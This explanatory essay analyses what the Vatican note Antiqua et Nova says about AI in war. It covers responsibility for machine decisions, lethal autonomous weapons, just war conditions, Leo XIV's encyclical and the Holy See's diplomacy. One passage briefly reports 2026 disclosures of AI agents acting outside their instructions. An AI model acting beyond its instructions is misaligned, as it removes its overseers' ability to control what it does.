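# What the Vatican note Antiqua et Nova (2025) says about AI in warfare

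## What is Antiqua et Nova, and how does it view machines?

*Antiqua et Nova* (Latin for "ancient and new") is a Vatican note on the relationship between artificial intelligence (AI) and human intelligence. The Dicastery for the Doctrine of the Faith, which handles questions of belief and morals, and the Dicastery for Culture and Education issued it jointly on 28 January 2025. Dicasteries are departments of the Catholic Church's central administration. Pope Francis had approved the text on 14 January. Six of the note's 117 numbered paragraphs, 98 to 103, concern war.

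The note's title comes from its opening words, which allude to a verse in Matthew's Gospel. Alexander Filipović, a social ethicist at the University of Vienna, points out in a May 2025 essay also titled *Antiqua et nova* that Matthew mentions the new before the old, while the dicasteries start from the tradition and look at the new technology from there. His observation also fits the paragraphs on war, where the dicasteries mostly apply long-standing ideas about responsibility and self-defence to a new kind of weapon.

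Antiqua et Nova is addressed first to people who hand on the Catholic faith, and paragraph 5 names parents, teachers, pastors and bishops. It is also meant to be accessible to a wider public, particularly people who think technology should serve the human person and the common good. Paragraph 5 does not list soldiers or defence ministries, but paragraph 43 extends the note's central criterion, the dignity of every human being, to everyone who develops, owns, operates, regulates or uses AI.

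After a short introduction, the second chapter describes what AI is, and the third gives a philosophical and theological account of human intelligence. The fourth sets out general ethical principles. The fifth, by far the longest, applies them under ten headings, including work, healthcare, education and privacy; warfare is the ninth. The sixth chapter is the conclusion. In paragraph 49, the dicasteries introduce the applications as illustrations of the earlier arguments, so a reader who starts with the warfare section at paragraph 98 misses most of the reasoning. Much of the material is Francis's own. *AI and the Vatican*, a commentary on the note, describes it as an attempt to gather his earlier speeches and messages on AI into one ordered text.

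### What authority the note has for Catholics

Vatican texts do not all carry the same share of the Church's teaching authority, which Catholics call the "magisterium". Under paragraph 18 of *Donum Veritatis* (Vatican, 1990), an instruction on the work of theologians, documents from the doctrinal office that a pope has expressly approved share in his "ordinary magisterium". This is his everyday teaching authority, as distinct from the rare solemn definitions that Catholics hold to be infallible. *Antiqua et Nova* qualifies because Francis approved it and ordered its publication, as its closing lines record. In November 2025, Cardinal Fernández presented a different papally approved note, on titles of the Virgin Mary. He said that its teaching becomes part of the ordinary magisterium and is authoritative, according to the USCCB's *Mary, mother of Jesus and all believers, is not co-redeemer,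 Vatican says* (2025), a news report from the US bishops' conference.

How a Catholic should respond to such a text depends on how firmly the Church proposes its teaching. Paragraph 23 of *Donum Veritatis* asks for the assent of faith to what the Church solemnly declares to be revealed by God, and for firm acceptance of truths that it teaches definitively because they are closely linked to revelation. Teaching that is not definitive calls for "religious submission of will and intellect", which means sincere acceptance and not just outward compliance. Nothing in the wording of *Antiqua et Nova* signals a definitive pronouncement, so this last response applies.

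An encyclical, a teaching letter from a pope, calls for the same response. Catholic World Report's *Why do popes issue papal documents and what are they?* explains that encyclicals also belong to the ordinary magisterium. An encyclical carries more weight than the note because it is a pope's own letter, while the note is a text by two dicasteries that a pope approved. Pope Leo XIV's 2026 encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* therefore ranks above the note where the two address the same subject.

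The authority of a papal speech is harder to judge. The words are the pope's own, but the Catholic broadcaster EWTN ranks addresses seventh among papal documents by weight, while encyclicals rank third. EWTN also quotes the Second Vatican Council, the assembly of bishops that met in the 1960s, on how to recognise what a pope means to teach: by the kind of document, how often he repeats a doctrine and his manner of speaking. By those criteria, a sentence from a speech gains weight when an approved note repeats it. Antiqua et Nova does this in paragraph 100, where it quotes Francis's statement to the G7 summit in June 2024 that no machine should ever choose to kill a human being. Such rankings are only a rough guide, however. The Jesuit magazine America (2024) noted that the Vatican has no hard and fast rules for them, partly because a single text can contain statements of different authority.

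The Vatican acknowledges in paragraph 24 of *Donum Veritatis* that Church teaching sometimes mixes solid principles with "contingent and conjectural elements", and that documents like *Antiqua et Nova* may have deficiencies. Theologians are still expected to accept such documents loyally as a rule, but they may question the timing, form or even content. In *Antiqua et Nova*, the claim that only human beings bear moral responsibility is plainly a principle. The claim that autonomous weapons make it easier to go to war is at least partly a judgement about how governments behave, so evidence could count for or against it.

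### Performing tasks and thinking

The principle about responsibility depends on an account of what machines are. In paragraph 10, the two Vatican dicasteries object to the common assumption that "intelligence" means the same thing in people and machines. They write that human intelligence belongs to the whole person, whereas AI research defines intelligence functionally, so a system counts as intelligent if it produces suitable responses, however it arrives at them. Their example is the Turing test, which a machine passes if a person cannot tell its behaviour from a human's. In paragraph 11, they answer that "behaviour" here covers only particular intellectual tasks and leaves out emotion, creativity, and moral and religious sensibility.

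Antiqua et Nova concludes in paragraph 12 that AI has "sophisticated abilities to perform tasks, but not the ability to think". A footnote allows people to say that machines think, provided they make clear that they mean calculation.

Thomas Banchoff, a scholar at Georgetown University, divides the case for this distinction into three parts in his 2025 essay for the Catholic magazine Commonweal: human intelligence is broader than calculation, since it includes willing, loving and choosing; it is embodied; and it develops through relationships with others. The note's third chapter adds that a machine learns from large sets of data, including records of human experience, while a person learns by having the experiences, with a body and a history of their own. The dicasteries infer from this, in paragraph 32, that AI "cannot currently replicate moral discernment", the ability to recognise what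 is right in a particular situation.

The word "currently" makes this look like a claim about today's technology, which a better system could disprove. Elsewhere the note makes a much stronger claim. It says in a footnote to paragraph 10 that if a future machine with general, human-level abilities appeared truly intelligent, it "would still remain functional in nature". No performance by a machine could refute this, because the note does not use performance to decide whether a machine is truly intelligent. Readers who share the Catholic belief in a spiritual soul have a reason to accept the claim, but others have less reason to. Even Banchoff, who finds the distinction convincing for now, allows that the gap between humans and machines may close if science someday explains consciousness and free will in material terms and engineers reproduce them. He also thinks it "far from certain" that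 the note's denial of real empathy in machines will remain true.

The difference between the two claims has practical consequences for weapons. If the objection were only that present systems judge badly, it would not apply to a future system that distinguished soldiers from civilians better than soldiers do. In paragraph 39, Antiqua et Nova makes an objection that would still apply to such a system.

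### Who answers for what a machine does

According to that paragraph, between a machine and a human being, only the human is a moral agent, someone who decides freely and accepts the consequences. *Antiqua et Nova* connects this with conscience, the inner awareness that calls a person to do good and avoid evil. A machine may produce the same output as a conscientious person, but on this view it has no conscience to follow or disobey, and nobody can meaningfully hold it accountable.

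Antiqua et Nova also quotes, in paragraph 46, a related distinction that Francis drew between choosing and deciding. A machine makes a technical choice, picking one option from several by fixed criteria or statistical inference. Human beings also choose, but they can decide "in their hearts" as well, and in the note's view they are responsible for those decisions.

Filipović thinks *Antiqua et Nova* separates people from technology too sharply. He argues that people always rely on tools to approach the true and the good, and that their relationships with machines change how they see themselves and the world. This is a fair criticism of the note's view of human knowledge. It weakens the argument about responsibility less, because a commander who sees the battlefield only through sensors and software is still the one who can be held accountable for what follows.

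Paragraphs 44 to 46 turn the principle into requirements. Suppose an army uses software to pick out vehicles for attack, and the software marks a civilian bus as a troop carrier. If it relies on a very deep neural network, a system that learns patterns from data through many layers of calculation, it is hard to reconstruct why it produced that result, and so hard to establish who was at fault (paragraph 44). *Antiqua et Nova* says that ultimate responsibility must rest with the human decision-makers, and that there must be accountability at each stage. In this case the stages would include the software's design and purchase, the orders for its use and the approval of the strike.

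The officer who accepted the result could not blame the software. Under paragraph 46, responsibility begins with those who develop, produce, manage and oversee a system, but its users share it, and people who follow a system's results are "ultimately responsible for the power they have delegated". Antiqua et Nova also calls for algorithms to be secure, robust and transparent, and warns users against depending on them too heavily. An officer who approved every recommendation without examining it would clearly be too dependent.

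Antiqua et Nova is clearer about whether someone is responsible than about how much, and it gives no rule for dividing blame between the engineer and the officer. Paragraph 45 adds that machines pursue goals people gave them, but people may lose some of their ability to control them as the machines learn more independently. An officer can certainly answer for the decision to deploy such a system. It is less clear whether he is guilty in the same way of a strike that nobody could have foreseen, and the note does not work through that case. It calls for regulation that keeps every legal entity accountable for its use of AI.

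Paragraphs 41 and 42 also give responsible people a standard for judging an AI application. They must examine its ends, the means it employs and the vision of the human person built into it, and ask whether all of these respect human dignity and promote the common good. A good purpose is therefore not enough. Defending a town from attack is a legitimate end, but a government would still have to justify its choice of weapon and consider what view of people the weapon embodies, for instance if its software reduced them to patterns in data. Andrea Tornielli (2025), in *AI*, a commentary in the Vatican newspaper, calls this evaluation of ends and means a fundamental criterion for deciding whether a use of AI is legitimate. He then applies the note's view of machines to war, saying that it is unacceptable to entrust a machine with the choice of taking human lives.

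### Autonomous weapons and legitimate defence

Antiqua et Nova uses the term "Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems" for weapons that can identify and strike targets without direct human intervention (paragraph 100). With an ordinary armed drone, a pilot at a distant control station watches the video, selects the target and fires. An autonomous weapon would search an area with its sensors, compare what it detected with a description of its targets, and attack when it found a match, without anyone approving that particular strike. People would still have designed the weapon, set its targets and launched it, so the definition rules out only direct human intervention. Software that only recommends targets to an officer falls outside the definition, though the requirements of paragraphs 44 to 46 still apply to it.

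The Church does not reject all use of arms, so its objection to these weapons cannot simply be that they kill. The Vatican's *Catechism of the Catholic Church*, the official summary of Catholic teaching, affirms in paragraph 2308 that governments have a right to defend themselves once all peace efforts have failed, as long as no international authority has the power to keep the peace. Paragraph 2309 then lists four conditions for legitimate defence by military force, all of which must hold at the same time:

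- The harm that the aggressor does to the nation or the community of nations must be lasting, grave and certain.
- Every other way of stopping it must have proved impractical or ineffective. This is the condition of last resort.
- Armed defence must have serious prospects of success.
- The use of arms must not cause evils worse than the one it is meant to remove. The destructive power of modern weapons counts heavily here.

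These are the traditional elements of just war theory. The Catechism leaves assessing them to the prudential judgement of those responsible for the common good, in practice the public authorities. A computer might estimate the chances of success or the likely number of deaths, but someone must still judge whether diplomacy has really failed and whether the remaining evil is grave enough to justify killing.

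An army that meets all four conditions must still obey moral law during the war, according to paragraph 2312. Paragraph 2313 requires humane treatment of non-combatants, wounded soldiers and prisoners. It also condemns deliberate violations of the law of nations and the orders that command them, and adds that "blind obedience" does not excuse those who carry them out. This rule assumes that a person receives the order and can refuse to carry it out.

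## What does it say about war and autonomous weapons?

Paragraph 98, the first of the six on war, is about peace and does not mention AI. The two Vatican dicasteries describe peace as more than the absence of war or a balance of power between enemies, and adopt Saint Augustine's phrase for it, "the tranquility of order". They say that force alone cannot create such an order. In their view, governments must build it principally through patient diplomacy, justice, solidarity and development, and must never let the tools that maintain peace justify injustice, violence or oppression.

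The words "alone" and "principally" in paragraph 98 leave room for armed defence, but successful deterrence is not enough to meet the paragraph's standard. If a government lined its border with sensors and automated guns and its neighbour never attacked, someone who equates peace with a balance of power would call that a success. Someone applying paragraph 98 would also have to ask what the guns do to refugees and farmers near the border, and whether the government has given up on diplomacy because it feels safe.

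### Distance from the battlefield and the ease of war

In paragraph 99, the dicasteries grant that AI's analytical abilities "could help nations seek peace and ensure security". They give no example, but software that searches satellite images for breaches of a ceasefire would probably qualify. Turning AI into a weapon, however, can be "highly problematic", and they offer two arguments for this. One is a quotation from Francis about weapons that soldiers operate from a distance:

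1. Remote control lessens people's perception of the devastation that their weapons cause. (Factual, offered without data.)
2. It also lessens their sense of responsibility for using those weapons. (Factual, offered without data.)
3. Conclusion: people come to approach the tragedy of war in a colder and more detached way.

Neither premise concerns AI. An ordinary drone has a pilot, who may watch a house for hours and then see on video what the missile did to it, while an artillery crew several miles away sees none of that. Distance therefore does not always dull perception, and Antiqua et Nova cites no research on drone pilots to show that it usually does. The argument fits autonomous weapons better than piloted drones, because someone who launches an autonomous weapon may never see the people it kills.

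The other argument is the dicasteries' own:

1. A state may go to war only as a last resort in legitimate self-defence. (Moral, from the Catechism.)
2. Autonomous weapons make war easier to wage. (Factual, offered without data.)
3. Governments that can wage war more easily are more likely to do so before they have tried everything else. (Factual, and unstated.)
4. Conclusion: autonomous weapons work against the principle of last resort.

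Antiqua et Nova adds that autonomous weapons could multiply beyond human oversight and set off a destabilising arms race, with catastrophic results for human rights. The footnotes to its paragraphs on war cite only Church texts, so evidence for the factual claims has to come from other sources.

The prediction of an arms race has some support from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which works to protect victims of war. The ICRC's *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons*, an advocacy paper for a November 2026 conference, describes an arms race already under way, with autonomous weapons in use and spreading fast while the number of armed conflicts grows. This does not show that the weapons make governments readier to fight, since wars also create demand for weapons. The heads of the UN and the ICRC share the dicasteries' worry. According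 to Silverman (2026), in *Pope Leo says AI ‘must be disarmed’ ahead of weapons talks*, they warned in August 2026 against designing weapons that make war easier to wage, though their warning is a judgement rather than a measurement.

The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) warns that police and other security forces could adopt autonomous weapons built to attack people. (The CCW is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty under which states discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva.) Human rights law lets police use force only when absolutely necessary, and the ICRC thinks such weapons would probably be incompatible with that rule.

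The argument about last resort has a weakness even if its factual premises are true. Any weapon that keeps soldiers out of danger makes war easier to wage, whether it is a long-range missile or an autonomous drone. Cheap autonomous weapons might also help a small country defend itself and so deter an attack. Antiqua et Nova says only that the ease of war "militates against" last resort, which is a reason for caution but not a prohibition.

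### Why a machine should not choose to kill

Paragraph 100 contains the objection that is specific to autonomous weapons. In steps, it runs as follows:

1. Lethal autonomous weapons can identify and strike targets without direct human intervention. (A definition.)
2. They lack the "unique human capacity for moral judgment and ethical decision-making". (A philosophical claim, which the dicasteries defend in earlier chapters.)
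3. They are therefore a cause for grave ethical concern.
4. "For this reason", Francis called for a reconsideration of their development and a prohibition on their use.

The fourth step does not follow from the third without further assumptions. A guided missile also lacks moral judgement, and few people would ban it on that ground alone. *Antiqua et Nova* seems to assume that only someone capable of moral judgement may decide that a particular person will die. It must also assume that a commander who launches an autonomous weapon has not already made that decision.

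A defender of autonomous weapons would dispute the second assumption. The commander is a moral agent, and might have judged that every armed soldier in a certain valley on a certain night was a legitimate target. The machine would merely carry out this judgement. The view in Antiqua et Nova that machines are never moral agents helps the defender, because it implies that the moral decision must lie with some human being.

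The best reply is that the commander judged a category of people and never considered the individual soldiers in the valley, one of whom may be wounded or trying to surrender. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons could be aimed at people without a significant risk of unlawful killings, including of wounded or surrendering soldiers. Vatican diplomats made a related argument in a paper for the November 2026 conference in Geneva, quoted in Catholic World Report's *Holy See to UN weapons conference* (2026). They said moral judgement involves "recognizing others as people", which nobody has done for a wounded soldier in the valley.

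The risk of unlawful killings could shrink as the technology improves. *The Pope's Mandate on AI Is a Moral Safeguard for Our Times*, a Council on Foreign Relations essay on Leo's encyclical, allows that AI may someday spare civilian lives in the last seconds of an autonomous attack. If such a weapon killed fewer civilians than soldiers do, anyone who judged only by results would want to keep it. A ban would then need a principle that holds whatever the results are. Francis supplied one in the last sentence of paragraph 100: "No machine should ever choose to take the life of a human being." According to a footnote, his reason is that human dignity itself depends on proper human control over the choices AI programs make. That is a complete argument for the ban if readers accept his reason, but those who don't will probably want to see casualty figures.

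In his earlier message for the 2024 World Day of Peace, Francis argued that because autonomous weapons lack moral judgement, they need "adequate, meaningful and consistent human oversight" (Holy See Press Office, 2023). He did not mention a ban. Antiqua et Nova uses the same reasoning to support the ban he requested at the G7 summit six months later.

### Mass destruction, misuse and scrutiny

Paragraph 101 of *Antiqua et Nova* says it is "a small step" from machines that kill precisely on their own to machines capable of large-scale destruction. It reports that some unnamed AI researchers see an "existential risk" in such technology because it could act in ways that threaten the survival of whole regions or of humanity. The note itself adds only that the danger "demands serious attention" and makes a new attitude to war more urgent.

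*Antiqua et Nova* does not explain why the step is small. One possible route is through numbers, since machines that need no pilot can be launched by the thousand, and a thousand precise strikes can destroy a town. Another is through escalation. According to Catholic Culture's *Holy See articulates position on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the Vatican diplomats warned in their Geneva paper that the algorithms of opposing sides could interact in unforeseen ways and escalate a conflict beyond control. Both routes are plausible, but neither leads easily from a small autonomous drone to the end of humanity. That would probably require a link to nuclear weapons or something equally destructive, which paragraph 101 does not mention.

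Antiqua et Nova says in paragraph 102 that the "theoretical risks" of AI deserve attention, but that its misuse by people with malicious intentions is a "more immediate and pressing" concern. It reasons that AI extends human power, and that people have committed atrocities with the power they already had. The ICRC shares the concern about misuse, warning that armed groups could acquire or modify autonomous weapons made to attack people, and that criminals and terrorists might use them.

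The word "theoretical" is less accurate now. During 2026, AI developers disclosed cases in which their own AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, acted outside their instructions. These incidents came nowhere near threatening anyone's survival, so the dicasteries may still be right about which danger is more pressing. But loss of control now happens, and a military planner could not reasonably postpone preparing for it.

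The ranking also omits the danger that a lawful government may deploy a weapon that does not work well enough, which can happen without malice or loss of control over the machine. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, gave this as his reason for refusing to supply AI for fully autonomous weapons, as quoted in Aleteia's *AI weapons should never be used in war says Vatican* (2026). He said that today's most advanced systems were not reliable enough and would put American soldiers and civilians at risk. The dicasteries' general principles on robust algorithms cover this case, but paragraph 102 focuses on people with bad intentions, so an officer with good intentions might not think it applies to him.

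In paragraph 103, Antiqua et Nova says there must be a clear stand against all uses of technology that "inherently threaten human life and dignity", and calls for "the highest levels of ethical scrutiny" of AI weapons, both in development and in use. Every weapon threatens life in some sense, and the Church permits armed defence, so "inherently" must refer to a narrower group. Given paragraph 100, weapons that choose human targets are the obvious candidates, though the note does not name them here. It also does not say who should carry out the scrutiny, or what a weapon would have to do to fail it.

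### What the dicasteries ask for themselves

The request in paragraph 100 for a ban on autonomous weapons is Pope Francis's. The dicasteries clearly approve of it, since they present it as following from their own reasoning, but they never say themselves that states must prohibit these weapons. Their own requests, in paragraph 103, are for a stand against inherently threatening applications, careful discernment about military uses of AI, and the strictest ethical scrutiny of AI in armaments. Scrutiny would be pointless if every such weapon were already forbidden. Aleteia's headline, that the Vatican says AI weapons should never be used in war, therefore goes further than the text.

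Several terms also lack a definition that an army or a court could apply:

- **"Proper" human control.** Francis asked for "ever greater and proper human control", in the note's English version. ANSA's *Pope says no machine can take human life* (2024) has "more and more meaningful" instead, and neither adjective comes with a test. The US Department of Defense, for example, holds that human judgement over the use of force "does not require manual human control" of the weapon. Broader human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use it is enough, according to a March 2026 briefing paper quoted in ICN's *The Neanderthal and the Terminator*. An American official could call that proper control, while a campaigner for a ban would insist on a human decision before each strike.
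- **Development.** Paragraph 100 reports a call to prohibit the use of autonomous weapons, but only to reconsider their development. A company could reconsider, decide to continue and build a weapon that nobody may use. Francis's speech does not settle the matter. In the translation given in the South China Morning Post's *Pope Francis urges ban on lethal AI weapons in historic G7 speech*, he asked leaders to "reconsider the development and use" of these weapons and "ultimately" to ban their use. Vatican diplomats have since asked for more. Crux's *Holy See renews call for moratorium on AI weapons development* (2026) reports that they want both development and use suspended.
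- **Systems that only recommend targets.** These fall outside the definition in paragraph 100 but seem to fall within paragraph 103, which covers military defence applications generally. Some scholars treat the two technologies together: Tamburrini (2024), in *L’IA nell’azione bellica*, argues that autonomous weapons and decision-support systems both increasingly conflict with ethical and legal requirements in war.

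### Three weapons

These gaps have different effects for a drone that picks its own human targets, a program that lists targets for an officer who approves each one within seconds, and an interceptor that automatically shoots down incoming missiles.

A drone that chooses whom to kill exactly fits the definition of lethal autonomous weapons in paragraph 100, and Pope Francis said no machine should ever make that choice. Restricting the drone to a certain area or time, or making it more accurate, would not remove the objection, because it would still choose whom to kill. If someone used it, paragraph 46 would make the people who delegated the power to kill responsible for the deaths, and paragraph 44 would require an account of every stage that led to them. The note is less definite about the manufacturer because its wording about development is loose.

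Antiqua et Nova makes the officer answerable for the targets he approves from the list (paragraphs 44 and 46), but it is unclear whether he may use the list at all. Paragraph 100 does not apply, at least on its face. If the program produces 180 targets an hour, the officer has 20 seconds for each, which is hardly enough to read the entry, let alone find out whether a family lives in the building. In practice, the program would then decide nearly all the strikes, even though the officer formally decides each one.

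*Antiqua et Nova* does not specify how long an officer must have, or how often he must reject a target, before his approval counts as a real decision. It would also be unfair to hold only the officer accountable, since paragraph 44 requires accountability at each stage, including from the superior who set the pace. An inquiry under paragraph 103 could well find the arrangement unacceptable, but the investigators would have to supply the standard themselves. Pope Leo's encyclical addresses this case more directly. Human Rights Watch's *Vatican Urges Strict Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in War* (2026) quotes him as saying that lethal decisions cannot be given to "opaque or automated processes".

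Read literally, paragraph 100 covers a missile interceptor, because the machine identifies a target and strikes it without direct human intervention, and the dicasteries do not limit "targets" to people. But their reasons barely apply. Destroying a missile does not require anyone to judge whether a person should die, and the interceptor may save a city. The word "lethal" may exclude it, though the dicasteries do not say so. Paragraphs 44, 46 and 103 still matter, because the system could mistake a passenger plane for a missile. Somebody would have to answer for that, and a serious ethical review would look for the possibility beforehand. Paragraph 99 also has some bearing, since a government that felt safe behind its interceptors might be more willing to start a war.

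Others have drawn the line between banned and permitted weapons that the dicasteries left out. The ICRC would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and allow the rest to target only objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks and warships. That would permit the interceptor, and also an autonomous weapon that destroyed a tank. The tank's crew would probably die, however, and it is doubtful whether Francis's sentence about taking human life allows that. InfoVaticana's *La Santa Sede pide en Ginebra prohibir las armas autónomas* (2026) reports that Vatican diplomats in Geneva also proposed a treaty that would ban some systems and regulate the others, with a moratorium while states negotiate it. But according to Catholic Culture, their ban extends to weapons whose use can be expected to cause accidental human casualties. An interceptor used over the open sea would presumably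 need only regulation, but one used above a crowded city, where the debris could kill people, might be banned.

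## What does it take from earlier Church teaching, and how has Leo XIV used it?

The six paragraphs on war have fifteen footnotes, numbered 179 to 193. Nine give the source of a quotation, and six cite passages that support a statement in the dicasteries' own words. Quotations make up about a quarter of the roughly 700 words in the Vatican's English text, and two thirds of the quoted words are Pope Francis's. The dicasteries also copied some older text without quotation marks. Three statements about peace in paragraph 98 come almost word for word from paragraph 2304 of the Catechism, which footnote 180 cites only as part of a range of sixteen paragraphs. With those statements included, about a third of the section is older text.

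### From nuclear weapons to autonomous ones

*Gaudium et Spes* ("joy and hope") is the Second Vatican Council's 1965 constitution on the Church in the modern world. The dicasteries rely on its paragraphs 77 to 82 for their account of peace and their warning about an arms race. In paragraph 101 of *Antiqua et Nova*, they repeat the Council's call to "undertake an evaluation of war with an entirely new attitude", which they consider more urgent than ever. The bishops made that call in paragraph 80 of the constitution, where they also condemned the indiscriminate destruction of whole cities as a crime against God and humanity. They were worried about weapons that kill too many people. An autonomous drone that kills one soldier raises a different problem, who decided that he should die, which the Council had no reason to consider in 1965.

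The dicasteries take a similar warning from paragraph 258 of *Fratelli Tutti*, Francis's 2020 encyclical on fraternity, about technologies that give war "an uncontrollable destructive power over great numbers of innocent civilians". Francis argued in the same paragraph that it had become very hard to speak of a "just war". The dicasteries do not quote that part, but Leo later built on it. To support their points about building peace and scrutinising military AI, the dicasteries also cite, without quoting, paragraphs 38 and 39 of *Dignitas Infinita*, the doctrinal office's 2024 declaration on human dignity. None of these passages discusses autonomous weapons. The dicasteries had three recent texts on that subject, all dated between December 2023 and June 2024.

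*Antiqua et Nova* draws most on Francis's *Artificial Intelligence and Peace* (2023), his message for the World Day of Peace on 1 January 2024. The message's sixth paragraph contains the remark about remote control, the phrase "grave ethical concern" and the reference to the human capacity for moral judgement. Francis applied "grave ethical concern" to research on autonomous weapons, while *Antiqua et Nova* applies it to the weapons themselves. An engineer working on a prototype therefore clearly falls under his sentence, but only arguably under the note's. Francis also wrote that autonomous weapons "can never be morally responsible subjects". The note says they "lack" the capacity for moral judgement, which a reader could take as a description of only today's models.

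The stronger claim remains in footnote 186, which quotes the Holy See Mission's *Statement at the opening of Working Group II on Emerging Technologies*, delivered to the UN Disarmament Commission on 3 April 2024. The statement says that autonomous weapons without appropriate human control raise fundamental ethical concerns because they can never be responsible subjects "capable of complying with international humanitarian law", the law on how armies may fight. The dicasteries never mention this law in the main text of paragraphs 98 to 103, but by 2026 it was central to the Vatican diplomats' case.

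### What Francis asked of the G7

In *An exciting and fearsome tool*, his address to the G7 leaders on 14 June 2024, Francis (2024) asked them to reconsider the development and use of autonomous weapons and "ultimately" to ban their use. Paragraph 100 of *Antiqua et Nova* omits "ultimately", so what he presented in English as a final goal reads like an immediate demand. The paragraph also calls for reconsidering only the weapons' development.

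The Italian text, *Uno strumento affascinante e tremendo* (Francesco, 2024), is closer to their paraphrase. Francis asks leaders to rethink the development and use of these weapons "per bandirne l'uso" (in order to ban their use), with no equivalent of the English text's "ultimately". In both languages, however, the first step toward a ban is more human control, and he does not ask for a ban on development.

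In the Italian, Francis called for control that is "significativo", or "meaningful", the usual adjective in UN talks on these weapons. The English translators chose "proper", so readers of the note may not realise that he was using the diplomats' term. He also said in Italian that no machine should ever choose *whether* to take a human life, where the English has "choose to take". A missile that calls off its own attack when its camera detects children has chosen whether to take a life, even though it has not chosen to take one. Francis was hardly objecting to such a missile, but anyone who drafted a treaty from his sentence would have to decide whether to allow it.

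Vatican diplomats had wanted a ban long before the speech, though the dicasteries credit only Francis. Catholic News Agency's *Holy See renews appeal to ban killer robots* (2018) reports that Archbishop Ivan Jurkovic, a Vatican representative to the UN, asked the CCW states in November 2018 to make "a courageous and enlightened decision" to prohibit autonomous weapons.

The dicasteries seem to have added four ideas to this borrowed material: that autonomous weapons work against the principle of war as a last resort, that precise killing machines are a small step from mass destruction, that malicious misuse is more pressing than AI's theoretical risks, and that AI in armaments needs the highest ethical scrutiny. The point about misuse is partly Francis's, since he had warned about weapons falling into the wrong hands, though he did not rank that danger above others. The section is mostly a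 compilation and offers no new theory of autonomous weapons. Its most substantial addition is the argument about last resort, which Pope Leo chose for his encyclical.

### What Leo made stricter

In *Magnifica Humanitas*, published on 25 May 2026, Leo XIV cites paragraph 99 of the note in his paragraph 197 and attributes the argument to "the Holy See". He then cites the note's paragraph 103 for limits on military AI. His wording is stronger than the note's in both cases, at least in English. In paragraphs 199 and 200, he adds three criteria for judging military technology, which concern responsibility, time for judgement and the protection of civilians, and then three requirements that he calls non-negotiable.

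| Subject | *Antiqua et Nova* | *Magnifica Humanitas* |
|---|---|---|
| Last resort | The ease of war "militates against" it (99) | The ease of deployment "violates" it (197) |
| Military AI in general | "Highest levels of ethical scrutiny" (103) | "Most rigorous ethical constraints" (197) |
| Responsibility | Accountability at each stage (44) | An identifiable and verifiable chain of responsibility (199), and decisions that people can reconstruct afterwards (200) |
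| Speed | Nothing in the war section | Never the supreme motive for irreversible decisions (199) |
| Civilians | Only in connection with mass destruction (101) | Target selection must not confuse them with combatants (199) |
| Human control | "Ever greater and proper" (100, quoting Francis) | "Effective, self-aware and responsible" (200) |
| International action | Francis's call for a ban on use (100) | A "shared framework" to curb the arms race and protect civilians (200) |

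The change from "militates against" to "violates" is hard to defend if read literally. A weapon that is easy to deploy only makes a premature war more tempting, and the government that starts such a war violates the principle. Replacing "scrutiny" with "constraints" is a clearer improvement, because a defence ministry can scrutinise a weapon strictly and still approve it, whereas a constraint rules something out. Leo also applies the constraints to all AI in warfare, including software that recommends targets.

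Leo XIV's requirement that all systems "used in a war setting" allow people to retrace how a decision came about probably has the most practical force. The dicasteries had only pointed out how difficult this can be. Leo does not say how detailed the reconstruction must be. If a log of sensor readings, software outputs and human approvals is enough, armies could comply fairly easily. If investigators must be able to explain why a neural network mistook a civilian bus for a troop carrier, many image-recognition systems would fail to meet the requirement. Either way, it covers missile interceptors, to which most of the dicasteries' reasons barely apply. Leo has another reason to watch such systems, since he warns in paragraph 183 that armies can quickly use defensive technology to attack.

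Leo doesn't set a minimum time for approving a target either, even for an officer who has 20 seconds for each one. But an investigator could now ask whether the officer's superiors put speed above everything else when they set that pace. The demand for "self-aware" control is another reason to question the pace, because someone who approves targets by reflex is barely aware of making a decision.

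Leo is also firmer about the people who make the weapons. In paragraph 199, he says that those who design and train a system must answer for their decisions, along with those who authorise and employ it. In paragraph 209, he places a particular responsibility on everyone involved in research, including business owners and investors. Francis had only asked companies to reconsider developing autonomous weapons, but on Leo's account a company that builds one shares responsibility for the consequences with the army.

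In paragraphs 197 to 200, Leo does not repeat Francis's call for a prohibition, which the note includes. He forbids people to hand lethal decisions to machines, which would exclude most autonomous weapons if governments complied, but he does not ask states to ban them by law. *Pope Leo wants to disarm AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that five months later he urged a ban on lethal autonomous weapons ahead of the November talks in Geneva.

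### Last resort without just war theory

In paragraph 192, Leo calls just war theory "now outdated" because people have too often used it to justify any kind of war, though he makes an exception for self-defence "in the strictest sense". In paragraph 197, he draws on the note's paragraph 99 to object to weapons that undermine the principle of war as a last resort. But last resort is one of the traditional conditions of a just war, so if the theory is outdated, it is not obvious why anyone should object to a weapon for undermining it.

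Leo XIV seems to reject less than the phrase suggests. In paragraph 189, he recalls with approval an earlier conviction that war should remain a last resort within strict ethical and legal limits. In paragraph 203, he regrets that people now regard proportionality in responding to aggression as naïve. His footnote to the word "outdated" quotes *Fratelli Tutti*, where Francis acknowledges that the Catechism allows armed defence under "rigorous conditions" but complains that this is easily interpreted too broadly, even to justify preventive attacks. On this reading, the conditions still limit self-defence, and Leo rejects the theory only as a justification for other wars. The argument about last resort would then still hold, because the dicasteries tied it to "legitimate self-defense" from the start.

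This is probably the most coherent reading, but it does not settle what self-defence in the strictest sense includes. Suppose one country invades another and a third sends troops to help the victim. The Catechism's conditions mention harm to the community of nations, so they could cover the third country, though Leo's phrase might not. The argument also does not count against a country that starts using autonomous weapons after an invasion has begun. That country has already reached its last resort, so the objection to its weapons must rest on the delegation of lethal decisions.

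According to InfoVaticana, Cardinal Michael Czerny repeated the claim about just war in November 2026, saying at a presentation of the encyclical in Sofia that Leo considers the theory superseded. The Vatican's diplomats in Geneva did not address the question that week. They argued from international humanitarian law, which binds both sides in a war regardless of who started it, so they did not need to say when armed defence is justified.

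### The Holy See in Geneva

The previous review conference of the CCW took place in December 2021. The Holy See was among the majority of states that wanted a legal and moral limit on autonomy in weapons, but the United States, the United Kingdom and Russia resisted, according to Vatican News' *Holy See urges international agreement on killer robots* (2021). Their resistance mattered a lot because the CCW decides by consensus.

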